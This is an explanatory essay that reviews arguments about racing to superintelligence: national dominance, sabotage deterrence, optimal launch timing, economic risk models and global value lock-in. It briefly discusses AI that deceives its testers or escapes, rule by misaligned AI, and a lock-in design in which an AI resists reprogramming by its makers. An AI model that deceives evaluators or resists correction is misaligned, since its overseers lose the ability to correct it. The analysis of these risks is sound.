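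China's future choices depend partly on what the United States does, whatever China is doing now. A government that announces it will win gives its rivals a reason to race and may convince them that mutual restraint is hopeless. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei about export controls but objects to his adversarial framing. He also complains that Amodei rules out doing much to slow down because others will go ahead regardless. Katzke and Futerman point out that the United States could keep a general technological advantage over China without racing to superintelligence.

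Much depends on this premise, as the rankings in *Against racing to AGI* show. After allowing for the dangers of racing and for doubts about dominance, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum rate racing alone as equal to mutual restraint. They rate a race between both sides as bad, but better than being the only one to hold back. On that ranking, a state never does worse by racing than by holding back. Restraint is the better choice only when they add the benefits of active cooperation, and only for a state that expects its rival to cooperate too.

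### Would the winner dominate?

Aschenbrenner illustrates a decisive advantage with the 1991 Gulf War, in which he says the American-led coalition had a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. If superintelligence compressed a century of military progress into a decade, a lead of two or three calendar years would produce the same technological gap. At that rate, the 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic hopes for would equal only 10 to 20 years of progress. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of months could be enough if the intelligence explosion is very fast.

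Iraq also had no nuclear weapons, but Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to overcome those too. He expects better sensors to find submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of mouse-sized drones to sabotage them, and robot factories to build thousands of interceptors for each incoming missile. According to Rendall and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat these methods and that even a superintelligence would struggle to get round them. An attacker would have to stop nearly all of a country's warheads, because even a few could inflict terrible damage. New weapons also take time to procure and produce, however quickly AI designs them. Still, nobody can test any of this, and Rendall and colleagues liken people speculating about it to gorillas trying to imagine how humans might defeat them.

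The size of the lead also matters. *Against racing to AGI* illustrates this with numbered levels of AI. An army with level-30 AI might crush one with level-15 AI but gain little over one with level 29. Followers may find it easy to stay close, since they can copy methods, train on the leader's outputs or steal the model outright. Observers generally rate AI companies' computer security at two or three on a five-level scale, and only level five would stop a top-priority attack by a well-resourced government. Aschenbrenner called it trivial for China to infiltrate American labs, and warned that a thief willing to take less care could reach superintelligence first. Even a country that starts well ahead therefore has a real chance of losing the race.

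Chips are harder to steal than algorithms, and a country that stole an automated researcher would still need chips to run millions of copies. In 2024 Aschenbrenner thought China had a reasonable chance of making good enough AI chips at scale within a few years and could outbuild the United States in power stations. Anthropic cites a more recent analysis in which Huawei produces only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Another study estimates that tighter controls would give the United States about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. Yet Anthropic put the American lead in capability at only "at least several months", even though much of this advantage in compute was already in place.

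An intelligence explosion might turn those months into a huge lead, especially if the leader also had more chips. This is the best reply to doubts that one country could dominate, but it makes the third danger worse. A country gains a decisive advantage from AI only if it can control that AI. Katzke and Futerman argue that only extremely fast progress could give one country a lead its rivals couldn't close, and such progress would leave the least time to learn how to control the AI.

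### Would anyone spend the lead on safety?

Aschenbrenner wants the leading country to use its lead first for safety work and then for bargaining, but these uses compete. Suppose a country is 18 months ahead and spends 12 of them on safety. It then has a six-month lead left for bargaining with its rival. If a lead of a few months is decisive, as he thinks possible, that is enough. If dominance takes a couple of years, any delay would give up the advantage the country was racing for. Theft could also shrink the lead during the delay.

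The leader may never choose to wait. Aschenbrenner himself wrote in 2024 that no lab had shown much willingness to make costly sacrifices for safety. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite reports that OpenAI broke a promise to give 20% of its computing power to a team working on controlling superintelligence. OpenAI disbanded that team in 2024. Governments might do no better. Rendall and colleagues say the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned, that is, act as its makers intend. A leader may also not know how far ahead it is, because tests of AI capability are imprecise and rivals keep secrets. A cautious government would probably assume that its lead was smaller than its advisers said, and hurry as a result.

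A national lead does not give any one company room to slow down. If three American companies are level and all a year ahead of China, each still risks losing customers by pausing. A single government project would solve this problem, but it would also leave fewer people in control of the technology. In his 2024 summary for the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, Aschenbrenner expected something like such a project by 2027 or 2028.

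Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing undermines much of the safety research that supporters of racing are counting on. That research is designed to show when a system has become too dangerous to develop or release, which helps only if someone can stop when the results are bad. They accept that researchers may need advanced AI to learn how to control advanced AI. But if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of AI before the next.

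Keeping AI obedient would also remove only one of the five catastrophic risks they list. The others are misuse by whoever controls the AI, preventive war, a series of disruptions that ends in social collapse, and a gradual, unintended handover of power. Legislatures and diplomats would have to deal with much of this, and AI cannot speed up their work nearly as much as it can speed up computer science. Even if a lead of a year or two gave developers ample time for the technical work, it might be far too short for the political work.

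### Would a rival attack first?

Katzke and Futerman think that if the United States raced to build superintelligence, China would either keep pace by stealing the results or, if it could not, might start a preventive war to stop the United States from becoming too strong. It might attack data centres or chip factories before the project finished, perhaps hoping to keep the war limited. They see three ways to avoid such an attack, none of which suits the strategy. China might not understand what was at stake, but then there would be no race to win. The United States might hide its progress, but it could hardly hide the buildings, electricity and researchers involved. Or China might think it could still win, but then the race would be too close to leave any margin for safety. A lead large enough to allow caution would therefore also give a rival good reason to attack.

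The dilemma is probably too simple. A government's spies might steal enough to make it less desperate but not enough for it to catch up, and nuclear weapons deter attacks on data centres as well as cities. Rendall and colleagues, who share Katzke and Futerman's worry, give several reasons to doubt that a war would happen. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Attacks might not destroy a rival's programme, and it is hard to imagine a government risking nuclear war over research that looks harmless.

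Katzke and Futerman think the risk of war would grow if a rival's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion. The United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis, and a government might do the same to avoid permanent subordination. AI capability is harder to count than planes or missiles, so both sides might think they would win. A race would also raise tensions over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which players who fell behind regularly resorted to direct military conflict, although people take risks in games that they would not take in office.

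A government could start a war just because it believes its rival is about to become dominant. Doubts about whether superintelligence could defeat a nuclear power are therefore little comfort unless the governments involved share them. Public talk of military superiority makes governments less likely to share those doubts.

### Could the threat of sabotage keep the peace?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes using this danger to create stability. It is by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They call their system of deterrence mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. As *Against racing to AGI* describes it, a state that saw a rival trying to build superintelligence would begin with covert sabotage, and could then move to open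 cyberattacks and, as a last resort, missile strikes on data centres. If every government expected this, none would try. Hendrycks and colleagues think deterrence would cost states less, and fail less often, than trying to beat their rivals to superintelligence.

Governments could threaten to attack rivals' bids for superintelligence without signing a treaty, which is an attraction if those rivals refuse to negotiate. But every government would have to know roughly what would trigger an attack and believe that the others would carry it out. Cold War early-warning systems sometimes gave false alarms of missile launches, but both sides agreed on what a launch was. The line between an ordinary training run and a bid for superintelligence is less clear, and it would move as algorithms improved. A government might bomb a data centre because it wrongly thought its rival was training a dangerous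 system there.

The milder options might also stop working. States would guard their most important projects heavily and could use AI to find and fix weaknesses in their software. Cyberattacks have rarely caused severe, targeted damage, even in wars involving states with strong cyber forces. If sabotage failed, only missiles would be left, and the system would depend on threats that a nuclear-armed rival might not believe.

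Even successful deterrence would probably be temporary. Better chips and algorithms would eventually let states build dangerous systems without huge data centres, and attacks on data centres do little to stop that progress. States might also train their AI systems to outwit and overpower hostile ones, which could encourage the power-seeking that people fear. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not decide whether deterrence is still worth trying. It might give safety researchers more years to work, and an unrestrained race could also lead to war.

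Deterring rivals by threatening sabotage would be safer if each government could check what the other was building, because it would be less likely to attack by mistake. This gives even hostile states a reason to accept inspections. Deterrence could therefore be a step towards an agreement, although repeated sabotage would make one much harder to negotiate.

### Would a democratic winner be better?

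Anthropic gives a strong reason to fear an authoritarian victory. Dictators have always needed people to watch, arrest and punish others, and those people can refuse. If powerful AI did this work instead, a government that already represses its citizens could repress them much more thoroughly and might never fall. Anthropic cites the surveillance of ethnic minorities in Xinjiang as an early example.

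A democratic government would have access to the same technology, and whoever controlled the technology could turn it on their own country. Katzke and Futerman argue that a race makes this more likely because the project has to be fast and secret, which leaves little room for legislatures, courts or the public. Amodei's limit on how democracies should use AI is a partial answer, but somebody would have to enforce it against the people in charge of the most powerful system in the world. Katzke and Futerman suggest that the AI itself would need to put constitutional principles above its operators' orders, as a good soldier refuses illegal orders, but nobody yet knows how to guarantee that it would.

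The premise only requires a democracy to be the better bet, though, and one with a one-in-five chance of losing its freedoms might still be better than a government that never allowed them. But supporters of a lead should compare an authoritarian winner with a democracy as it would be after a secret crash programme, when it would look worse than it does now.

### If no rival will accept limits

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race. The payoffs they assign favour racing in that case, but they acknowledge that human extinction could be much worse than a rival's victory, which would count against racing.

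A rough calculation shows how the choice to race depends on how bad a rival's victory would be and how much racing adds to the risk of catastrophe. Suppose a country's rival is certain to build superintelligence, and the country values its own victory without a catastrophe at 1 and a catastrophe at 0. If the country stays out, the rival can take its time and has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. If both race, the country has a 60% chance of winning, but the chance of catastrophe rises to 20% whoever wins. Racing is then better if the country values a rival's victory without a catastrophe at less than about 0.83. If racing raises the chance of catastrophe to 40%, the break-even point falls to about 0.55. These numbers are invented, but with similar ones, racing makes sense for someone who thinks a Chinese victory would be nearly as bad as extinction and may not for someone who thinks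 it would be merely disappointing.

*Against racing to AGI* defines racing as both refusing to slow down and trying to slow rivals down. A country could try to stay ahead by slowing its rivals while remaining willing to slow down itself. Export controls on chips might widen its lead without hurrying its own developers, and the government could then require them to use the extra time for safety. China would still see the controls as hostile and might respond by racing harder, but this approach avoids some of the danger of going as fast as possible.

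A leader could also share its safety methods with rivals without a treaty, since no country benefits when a rival loses control of superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues note that the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing AI safety methods would be harder, because a method that makes a system more reliable may also make it more useful to an army. But a careful leader would at least have something to offer, and it could keep proposing limits in case its rival changed its mind.

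## What is lost if superintelligence comes later?

If a safe superintelligence could cure diseases, slow ageing and make poor countries rich, then with every year of delay people die who might have been saved, others stay poor, and science moves at the pace of human researchers. Humanity also spends longer exposed to engineered pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers that a trustworthy superintelligence might help prevent. The models of racing mostly leave out these losses. Opponents of a halt cite them when they deny that it is the safe option.

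### A break-even sum

About 60 million people die each year, roughly 0.75% of everyone alive. Suppose superintelligence would end all such deaths if it went well and kill everyone if it went badly. A one-year delay would then lead to the deaths of about 0.75% of everyone now alive. For the current population, the delay is worthwhile only if it cuts the chance of everyone dying by at least about 0.75 percentage points. The years of trials that new treatments would need hardly change this result, because delaying superintelligence by a year would also delay the treatments by a year.

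If superintelligence would prevent only some deaths, delay costs less:

| Share of deaths prevented | Lives lost per year of delay | Cut in risk that justifies a year's delay |
|---|---|---|
| All | 60 million | 0.75 points |
| Half | 30 million | 0.38 points |
| A quarter | 15 million | 0.19 points |
| A tenth | 6 million | 0.08 points |

The cut in risk needed to justify a delay is also smaller when launching is very dangerous, because many of the people who die during the delay would have died in the launch anyway. At a 50% risk, the required cut is half what it would be if the risk were near zero.

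Counting years of life instead of lives can also change the answer. Suppose AI gave each person it saved another ten years on average, while the average person would lose 50 years to extinction (the 40 they can expect now plus the extra ten). A year's delay would then have to reduce the risk of extinction by only 0.15 percentage points. But if AI could stop ageing altogether, an 80-year-old would have as much to gain as a child, and the required reduction would rise back to 0.75 points.

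The calculation also gives a rough upper limit on how long a delay can be worthwhile for people now alive. For a 5% risk that delay would remove completely, the limit is less than seven years if superintelligence would prevent all deaths, and about 27 years if it would prevent a quarter of them.

### Bostrom's surgery

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) gives the most detailed version of this argument. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise kill the patient. He counts only the interests of people alive today and leaves future generations for later work.

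Bostrom assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average. After a successful launch, their yearly risk of dying would fall to about 0.07%, the rate for healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice is to launch now or never, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − risk of extinction) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below 97%. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the cut-off would be 33%, or 67% if life also became twice as good.

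In practice, developers could launch later, after more safety work. Bostrom therefore supposes that the risk starts at p₀ and falls by a fixed fraction g each year. The best time to wait is

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

where r = −ln(1 − g), m₀ is the yearly death rate before launch (1/40) and m₁ is the rate afterwards (1/1,400). If the formula gives zero or less, the best choice is to launch at once. It recommends these delays:

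| Yearly fall in risk | Risk starts at 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | None | None | None | Never launch |
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

Waiting for decades is justified only if the risk is very high and safety is improving slowly. If safety improves quickly, a short wait is enough, and if it hardly improves, waiting achieves little.

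The formula also implies that developers should launch once the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), whatever the initial risk. If safety work cuts the risk by 50% a year, that threshold is about 3%. It rises to 19% if the cut is 10% a year, and to 69% if it is 1%. Someone who cared only about expected years of life would therefore accept risks that most people would consider far too high.

Bostrom then relaxes some assumptions. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year, the best delay in the basic model is zero. It becomes 29 years if people discount future years of life by 3% a year. If life after AI is also twice as good, the best delay drops back to zero, and if each extra year of life is worth a little less than the one before, it rises to 4.4 years. If the risk instead falls by 50% a year, the best delay stays between three and four years under all these changes.

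Bostrom's model favors launching too early because it assumes a constant death rate. For people to have 40 years left on average, that rate has to be 2.5% a year, more than three times the real rate. Today's population is fairly young, so most of its deaths will come decades from now, and fewer people would die during a short delay than the model implies. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the optimal delay in the model is eight months. With a death rate of 0.75%, the same formula gives about 11 years. The right delay is somewhat shorter, because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age, but it is still years rather than months. At a starting risk of 5%, launching immediately is still optimal under the formula, even with the lower death rate.

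### When a pause helps most

Safety research may go faster once researchers have the actual system to study. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, AGI is five years away and the risk falls by 5% a year until it arrives. The risk then falls at 70% a year for about four months, at 25% a year for another year, then at 5% and eventually 2%. The best pause after reaching AGI is about nine months if the risk starts at 20%, and 1.3 years if it starts at 50%.

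If developers could also choose how fast to reach AGI, at either of these starting risks they should get there as soon as possible and then pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He thinks a leading developer could pause for as long as its lead lasted, or the United States and China could suspend large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors checking that their biggest data centres were idle.

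These rates are guesses. If the pause comes late, a system capable enough to be worth studying might already be able to deceive its testers or escape. Governments would also need to prepare most of the agreement beforehand, since an intelligence explosion would leave little time to negotiate. Following the advice to hurry until then could make the agreement harder to prepare.

Bostrom also models developers who test the system as they go. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 3.9 to about 5 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, it shortens the pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years and slightly raises the risk. Expected benefit rises in both, because developers can launch sooner when the system looks safe and wait when it doesn't. An agreement that ends a pause when certain conditions are met should therefore do better than one that ends it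 on a fixed date, if the tests are informative and governments act on them.

### Who gains from speed, and who decides?

People who are old, ill or poor have more reason to want an early launch than people who are young and comfortable. Bostrom concludes that giving extra weight to the worst-off would shorten the best delay before launch. The best delay would be much longer if living far beyond 70 added little value, but he thinks people believe it adds little mainly because old age now brings illness and loneliness. He cites a study of hospital patients over 80, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life in exchange for excellent health.

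The Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that the calculation ignores what people want. He thinks most people would not accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000. He also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent, and argues that nobody should build superintelligence without the support of a solid majority of the world's population. The consent objection is strong against a company deciding alone but weaker as a case for delay, because people who would die waiting have not agreed to wait either.

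In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the researcher Jan Kulveit argued that people alive today want their children to be happy and the world not to end, which a sum of their own years of life leaves out. Bostrom replied that he was not endorsing the view he had analysed, only treating it as one part of a more complex morality. He had considered concern for relatives, but thought that worry about grandchildren and worry about grandparents might roughly cancel out.

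Another commenter pointed out that a failed launch might be worse than death, for instance if a few people used AI to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. The model leaves out this possibility because it gives a catastrophe a value of zero. Anyone who takes it seriously should favor waiting longer, even if they care only about themselves.

People would also lose less from a delay if medicine could slow ageing without superintelligence. In Bostrom's example, people become confident that the rate of age-related decline will drop by 90% within five years. Waiting 50 years for superintelligence might then make sense, because people alive today would lose no more than they would by waiting less than ten years at today's death rates. He does not estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, although his conclusions depend heavily on it. A ban on superintelligence that still allowed medical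 AI would therefore do less harm than a ban on all advanced AI, and might eventually make a long delay fairly harmless.

### Counting future generations

The basic model adds up expected years of life, so a 50% chance that everyone dies counts the same as the certain death of a random half of humanity. Most people would probably think the risk of extinction is worse, because the surviving half could have descendants.

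Bostrom argued in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that if people could eventually settle much of the universe, every year of delay would lose a vast number of worthwhile lives, but extinction would lose all of them. He concluded that standard utilitarians should maximise the chance of settling it safely, not the speed. For example, if the future could last a billion years at a constant value, a year's delay would lose a billionth of it. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would then be worth a delay of ten million years.

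Such a future would still be exposed to other threats during a delay. In Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), it is best to launch once another year of safety work would raise the chance of success by no more than a year of those other threats would lower it. Suppose other threats carry a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, and the risk from AI starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year. Someone who wanted to maximise humanity's chance of survival would wait about 29 years, compared with eight months in Bostrom's basic model for people alive today. This assumes that a successful launch would end the other threats. The wait is longer if some of them would remain after launch, and shorter if they are growing. Aschenbrenner similarly argued in a 2020 paper that faster growth can improve long-run survival by shortening the period in which humanity can destroy itself but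 is too poor to spend heavily on protection.

People disagree about how much future generations should count. A commenter who defended Bostrom's approach cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues, in which people did not find extinction uniquely bad when asked in the simplest way. Critics replied that governments plan decades ahead for climate change and store nuclear waste for centuries. But even a fairly modest concern for the future lowers the cut in risk needed to justify a year's delay. If the survival of future generations matters nine times as much as the lives of everyone now alive, the required cut falls from 0.75 to 0.075 percentage points.

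### How much risk is growth worth?

The economist Charles Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, starts from prosperity instead of medicine. In his simplest model, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction in each year that society uses it. Society can stop at any time and keep the wealth it has gained. It should carry on until

value of a year of life ÷ a year's consumption = growth rate ÷ yearly risk

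The right-hand side is 10 in this example. Jones puts the left-hand side at about 6 today, and it rises as people get richer because they have more to lose and less use for extra money. How quickly it rises depends on γ, which measures how fast extra consumption loses its value. Each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being if γ is 1, and less than the previous doubling if γ is higher.

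| γ | Years of using AI | Consumption at the end | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times today's | 2% |

A small change in how people value money determines whether society should accept a one-in-three chance of extinction or almost no chance. If the yearly risk is 2%, society should not use the AI at all.

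If γ is 2, even unlimited wealth would justify a one-off risk of at most about 14%. But Jones finds that people should tolerate much more risk if AI also lowers death rates, because extra years of life do not lose their value as extra goods do.

Poorer people might reasonably accept more risk for growth alone. With γ at 1, someone who consumes a tenth as much as a richer person values a year of life at about 3.7 times their yearly consumption, compared with 6 times for the richer person. At a yearly risk of 2%, the poorer person would want to use AI for 13 years, while the richer person would not use it at all. This assumes that the growth reaches the poor, which depends on who controls the technology and whether they share it.

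The basic model assumes AI is equally dangerous whenever society uses it. This is an important limitation, because it means waiting can never make AI safer. Houlden's 2024 extension of *The AI Dilemma* lets safety improve during a pause. The original results contained a coding error, and a correction in August 2025 showed that a pause was the best choice in some cases that the first version had missed.

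### The free-market case

Industry groups and free-market writers argue more broadly that restrictions would hold back progress. ITIF, an American technology think tank, warns in *Banning AI Superintelligence Would Be a Historic Mistake* (2025) that a ban would halt scientific progress and weaken the economy and national security. It calls the proposals speculation and prefers monitoring incidents and auditing high-risk systems. In Faster, Please!'s *FP! Week In Review #41* (2026), the writer James Pethokoukis makes a similar point about a smaller obstacle, New York's one-year moratorium on very large new data centres. He predicts that such opposition will make them slower and more expensive to build.

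If the risk is negligible, this argument is right, because a delay would sacrifice lives and money for nothing. But most supporters of a halt think the risk is large, so the argument will not persuade them unless it shows that they are wrong. ITIF also points to breakthroughs that existing AI is making possible in medicine, materials and climate research. A ban on superintelligence need not stop people using those systems, and supporters of a verified slowdown expect very fast growth even under its limits. A delay would therefore lose only the benefits that superintelligence would bring beyond those of weaker AI.

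ITIF adds that countries fall behind when they restrict inquiry. That is a good reason for one country not to stop alone, but a much weaker argument against an agreement that also binds its rivals.

### How fast does safety improve, and does the delay end?

People who accept the same break-even calculation can still disagree about whether to wait, because they expect the extra time to achieve different things. With the 75% starting risk and the rate of safety progress from Gan's model of racing companies, Bostrom's formula gives an optimal wait of about 3.4 years, even though it leaves out future generations and uses too high a death rate. Gan's common speed limit adds a little over four years. The two models therefore give fairly similar delays when they use the same risk and rate of progress, although the papers seem to be on opposite sides.

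The decades-long moratorium that Barnett and Scher describe is harder to justify if only people alive today count. It makes sense for them if the risk is extremely high and safety improves slowly, or if superintelligence would add only a few years to their lives. Otherwise, its supporters have to give substantial weight to future generations. Nobody has measured how quickly safety research reduces the risk of extinction, and researchers might learn little during a halt that kept them from studying more capable systems.

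A delay also has to end for people to get the benefits. Suppose a delay would cut the risk from 20% to 10%, and ignore the deaths in the meantime. On Bostrom's figures, launching now gives each person alive today an expected 1,120 years of life, and a delay that certainly ends gives them 1,260. If the delay becomes permanent, they get only 40. A chance of about 11% that governments never lift the halt would cancel the gain. Someone who mainly cares about humanity's survival would accept a much higher chance of a permanent halt, because humanity could survive for a long time without superintelligence and might later decide to build it.

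## Could a global regime lock in a narrow set of values?

A regime strong enough to control AGI everywhere could make its decisions permanent, including bad ones, because no outsider would remain to resist it or to show that something else works better. A halt that governments never lift is one example. In MacAskill's terms, humanity would survive but might never flourish. Some critics of coordination think this danger is greater than the danger from AI itself.

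### How AI could make an institution permanent

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that AGI would make it possible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. It defines global value lock-in as a sharp narrowing of the values that powerful people and institutions might hold, after which those people and institutions will very probably never adopt any others. This could result from a dictator's whim, or from the choice of a thoughtful society that was still open to argument but had already heard most of the arguments.

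Such an institution would need a lasting record of what its founders wanted. Writing serves this purpose poorly, since nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a moral problem created by new technology. With AGI, the founders could store an entire mind, such as an AI that had discussed many difficult cases with them, and the institution could consult it forever. Copying would protect it from decay. For example, suppose each copy of a piece of data has an independent 1% chance of being corrupted between checks, and the institution trusts whatever most copies agree on. Three copies would cut the chance of an error to 0.03%, and five would cut it to 0.001%. Keeping copies on different continents would also protect against a local disaster.

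The institution would then need staff who did what the founders intended. Human officials have their own ambitions, but designers could give AI systems the institution's goal and test them in many simulated situations. An AI that keeps learning might still change its values, so for important decisions the institution could start a fresh copy that had not drifted. It could also brief several copies differently and have them debate or vote. If certain ideas repeatedly changed the AI's views, the institution could prevent the AI from encountering them, and in the extreme case could stop all progress in philosophy.

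Finally, the institution would have to prevent anyone from overthrowing it. If it already dominated the world's economy and armed forces, it could build loyal AI systems that far outnumbered everyone else. It might need only enough surveillance to stop people from making weapons of mass destruction, setting up a rival power or leaving to settle space.

These abilities would weaken the forces that have changed or ended governments in the past:

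| Cause of change | Past example | Why it might disappear |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign intervention | Nazi Germany's "Thousand-Year Reich" fell after 12 years | A world regime has no foreign rivals |
| Ageing and death | New leaders changed course in the Soviet Union and China | AI does not age, and medicine might stop people ageing |
| New technology and social change | The printing press helped Protestantism to spread | Inventions run out, or no newcomer can use them to overtake the regime |
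| Rebellion | Soldiers launch coups or refuse to stop them | Loyal AI replaces soldiers and police |

Stopping rulers from ageing would probably not be enough by itself to lock in their values. Finnveden and colleagues mention an analysis in which dictators who didn't age would hold power for only four more years on average, presumably because most lose it in other ways.

### Why outside rivals matter

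A regime with AGI might prevent coups and outlive its founders, but it would still have neighbours unless it covered the whole world.

The example of freer countries can weaken a totalitarian government. The economist Bryan Caplan thinks Soviet party members lost faith in communism because people elsewhere were obviously richer and happier. On Econlib (2005), he wrote that a totalitarian government needs successors who believe in it, but as long as freer countries exist, it has to expose those successors to demoralising outside influences or fall dangerously behind. He concluded that the great technological danger was anything that helped to solve the problem of succession, and the great political danger was movement towards world government. AGI could solve the problem of succession, and critics fear that an international agreement on AGI would be a step towards world government.

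Rivals can also end a ban on a technology. Japan almost completely suppressed guns while it was isolated, but its government rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853. If every country had banned AGI, there would be no outside rival to force a similar reversal.

The winner of an AGI race could also lock in its own values, since the first AGI project might grow into a world government that countries never agreed to. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* tentatively prefers that this project be public, because a private company's AGI would by default serve the chief executive or follow the company's governing rules.

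### What the argument leaves open

Finnveden and colleagues claim that this kind of lock-in is feasible but say little about how likely it is. They accept that very few people might choose to build an institution they could not later change, or that most people might reach similar moral views after enough thought. They are fairly sure that an institution could preserve its founders' intentions and protect itself, but less sure that AI would keep following those intentions. Their argument also assumes that people learn to align AI. If people never do, the more likely result is rule by misaligned AI.

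They also think some stability would be good. People might want to guarantee basic rights for ever, or to prevent anyone from using a weapon that could end civilisation. An institution could even resist every kind of change except the kinds people endorse, such as change through voting or moral reflection. Whether a regime's stability is good depends on which decisions it fixes and how people could still revise them.

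The mechanism also depends on having AGI, so it is a weaker objection to a halt than to a joint project. A halt that worked would deny AGI to its own enforcers. They would still grow old, quarrel and rely on soldiers who might refuse orders, so most of the usual causes of change would remain. But the enforcers might secretly keep AGI for themselves, or use the halt to ensure they controlled it afterwards. Finnveden and colleagues also suspect that AI well below human level in some areas could be enough for extreme stability.

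### Through AI, a constitution or a ban

A joint project could lock in values by training them into its AI. Governments that disagreed could design an AI around a compromise and give it the military power to enforce that compromise. Finnveden and colleagues point out that this might solve an old problem in diplomacy, because no country would have to trust its rivals to keep their promises. But if the governments could easily reprogram the AI, each would worry that the others might do so. They would therefore have a reason to make the AI resist reprogramming, even by its makers.

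Even a constitution that nobody may amend can fail to lock in its values, because it needs people to enforce it. Judges can reinterpret it, officials can ignore it, and crowds can overthrow it. If loyal AI enforced it instead, these ways of escaping it might no longer work.

Such a constitution could also become permanent gradually. Governments might fund central enforcement just to keep an agreement going for a few decades. Keeping it going for centuries might then require few extra resources. Rules that make an agreement expire unless its members renew it could help, provided nobody could suspend those rules.

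A permanent ban on AGI would rule out every future that depends on AGI, but it would not impose a moral code. People could still disagree about religion, politics and the treatment of animals. However, the institutions that enforced the ban might later be used for other purposes.

### How a pause could become permanent

Matthew Barnett's *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023) makes the most detailed case that a temporary ban could become indefinite. (He is not the Barnett who wrote the halt proposal with Scher.) He estimated a 10% to 50% chance that society would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years with no fixed end date.

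Governments could pass such a ban deliberately or gradually end up with one. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy, which became part of a plan to close all its nuclear plants. In the United States, building a nuclear plant is legal, but regulators have tightened the rules so far that capacity has barely grown since 1990. Other moratoriums ended quickly, including the one scientists adopted in 1974 on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms.

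Matthew Barnett gives reasons to expect an AI pause to last. Companies required to prove that a system was safe might not manage it for decades, because an AI could hide its intentions even under close examination. Hardware would also keep improving. He says the price of computation has halved every two to three years, so it would fall by a factor of 10 to 32 over a ten-year pause. Lifting the pause could then cause a sudden jump in capability, which would give governments a reason to wait, and the potential jump would grow while they waited. People who feared for their jobs might also campaign to keep the ban.

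These reasons apply most strongly to a complete stop that ends only with proof of safety. A verified slowdown would let capability rise in smaller steps, leaving less room for a sudden jump. One commenter on the essay suggested allowing particular kinds of AI as experts found them safe, just as a ban on nuclear tests need not stop laboratory research. Matthew Barnett was unsure whether a brief pause would do more good than harm, and objected mainly to an indefinite one.

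### Would enforcement need a police state?

Matthew Barnett thinks an indefinite pause would probably require a world government and might well require a global police state. He compares countries that might break a ban on AGI to tax havens, small countries that profit by offering low rates even though most governments want to stop companies from escaping tax. A country that broke the ban could gain far more than a tax haven does, perhaps becoming richer within a decade than the rest of the world combined. Some countries might refuse to join the ban at all, and the others might go to war to make them.

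Enforcement would also get harder as AI became cheaper to train. Barnett cites an estimate that in computer vision, better algorithms halved the computation needed for a given result about every nine months. If AI in general followed that trend, and the price of computation halved every two and a half years, the cost of a training run that now costs $1 billion would fall as follows:

| Time | If hardware and algorithms improve | If only hardware improves |
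|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $27 million | $435 million |
| 10 years | $6,000 | $63 million |

Inspectors could probably find a $27 million project by watching large data centres, but they could not find a $6,000 one without watching ordinary people. A long ban would therefore have to slow research on algorithms, which Barnett notes could mean policing what people normally regard as free speech. To show how far this might go, he quotes a scenario by Bostrom in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and officers review anything that software finds suspicious. Barnett thinks a long pause would fail without something like this, though he does not accuse its supporters of wanting it.

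The AI researcher Nora Belrose (2023), in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, doubts that governments will agree on a global pause, but thinks enforcing one would risk permanent tyranny. Caplan warned on Econlib (2008) that people who want a world government to manage catastrophic risks could help bring about something worse. He gave a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years and last at least a thousand more. The legal scholar Ilya Somin also objects, in an essay for the Cato Institute, that people can leave a bad national government but not a bad world government.

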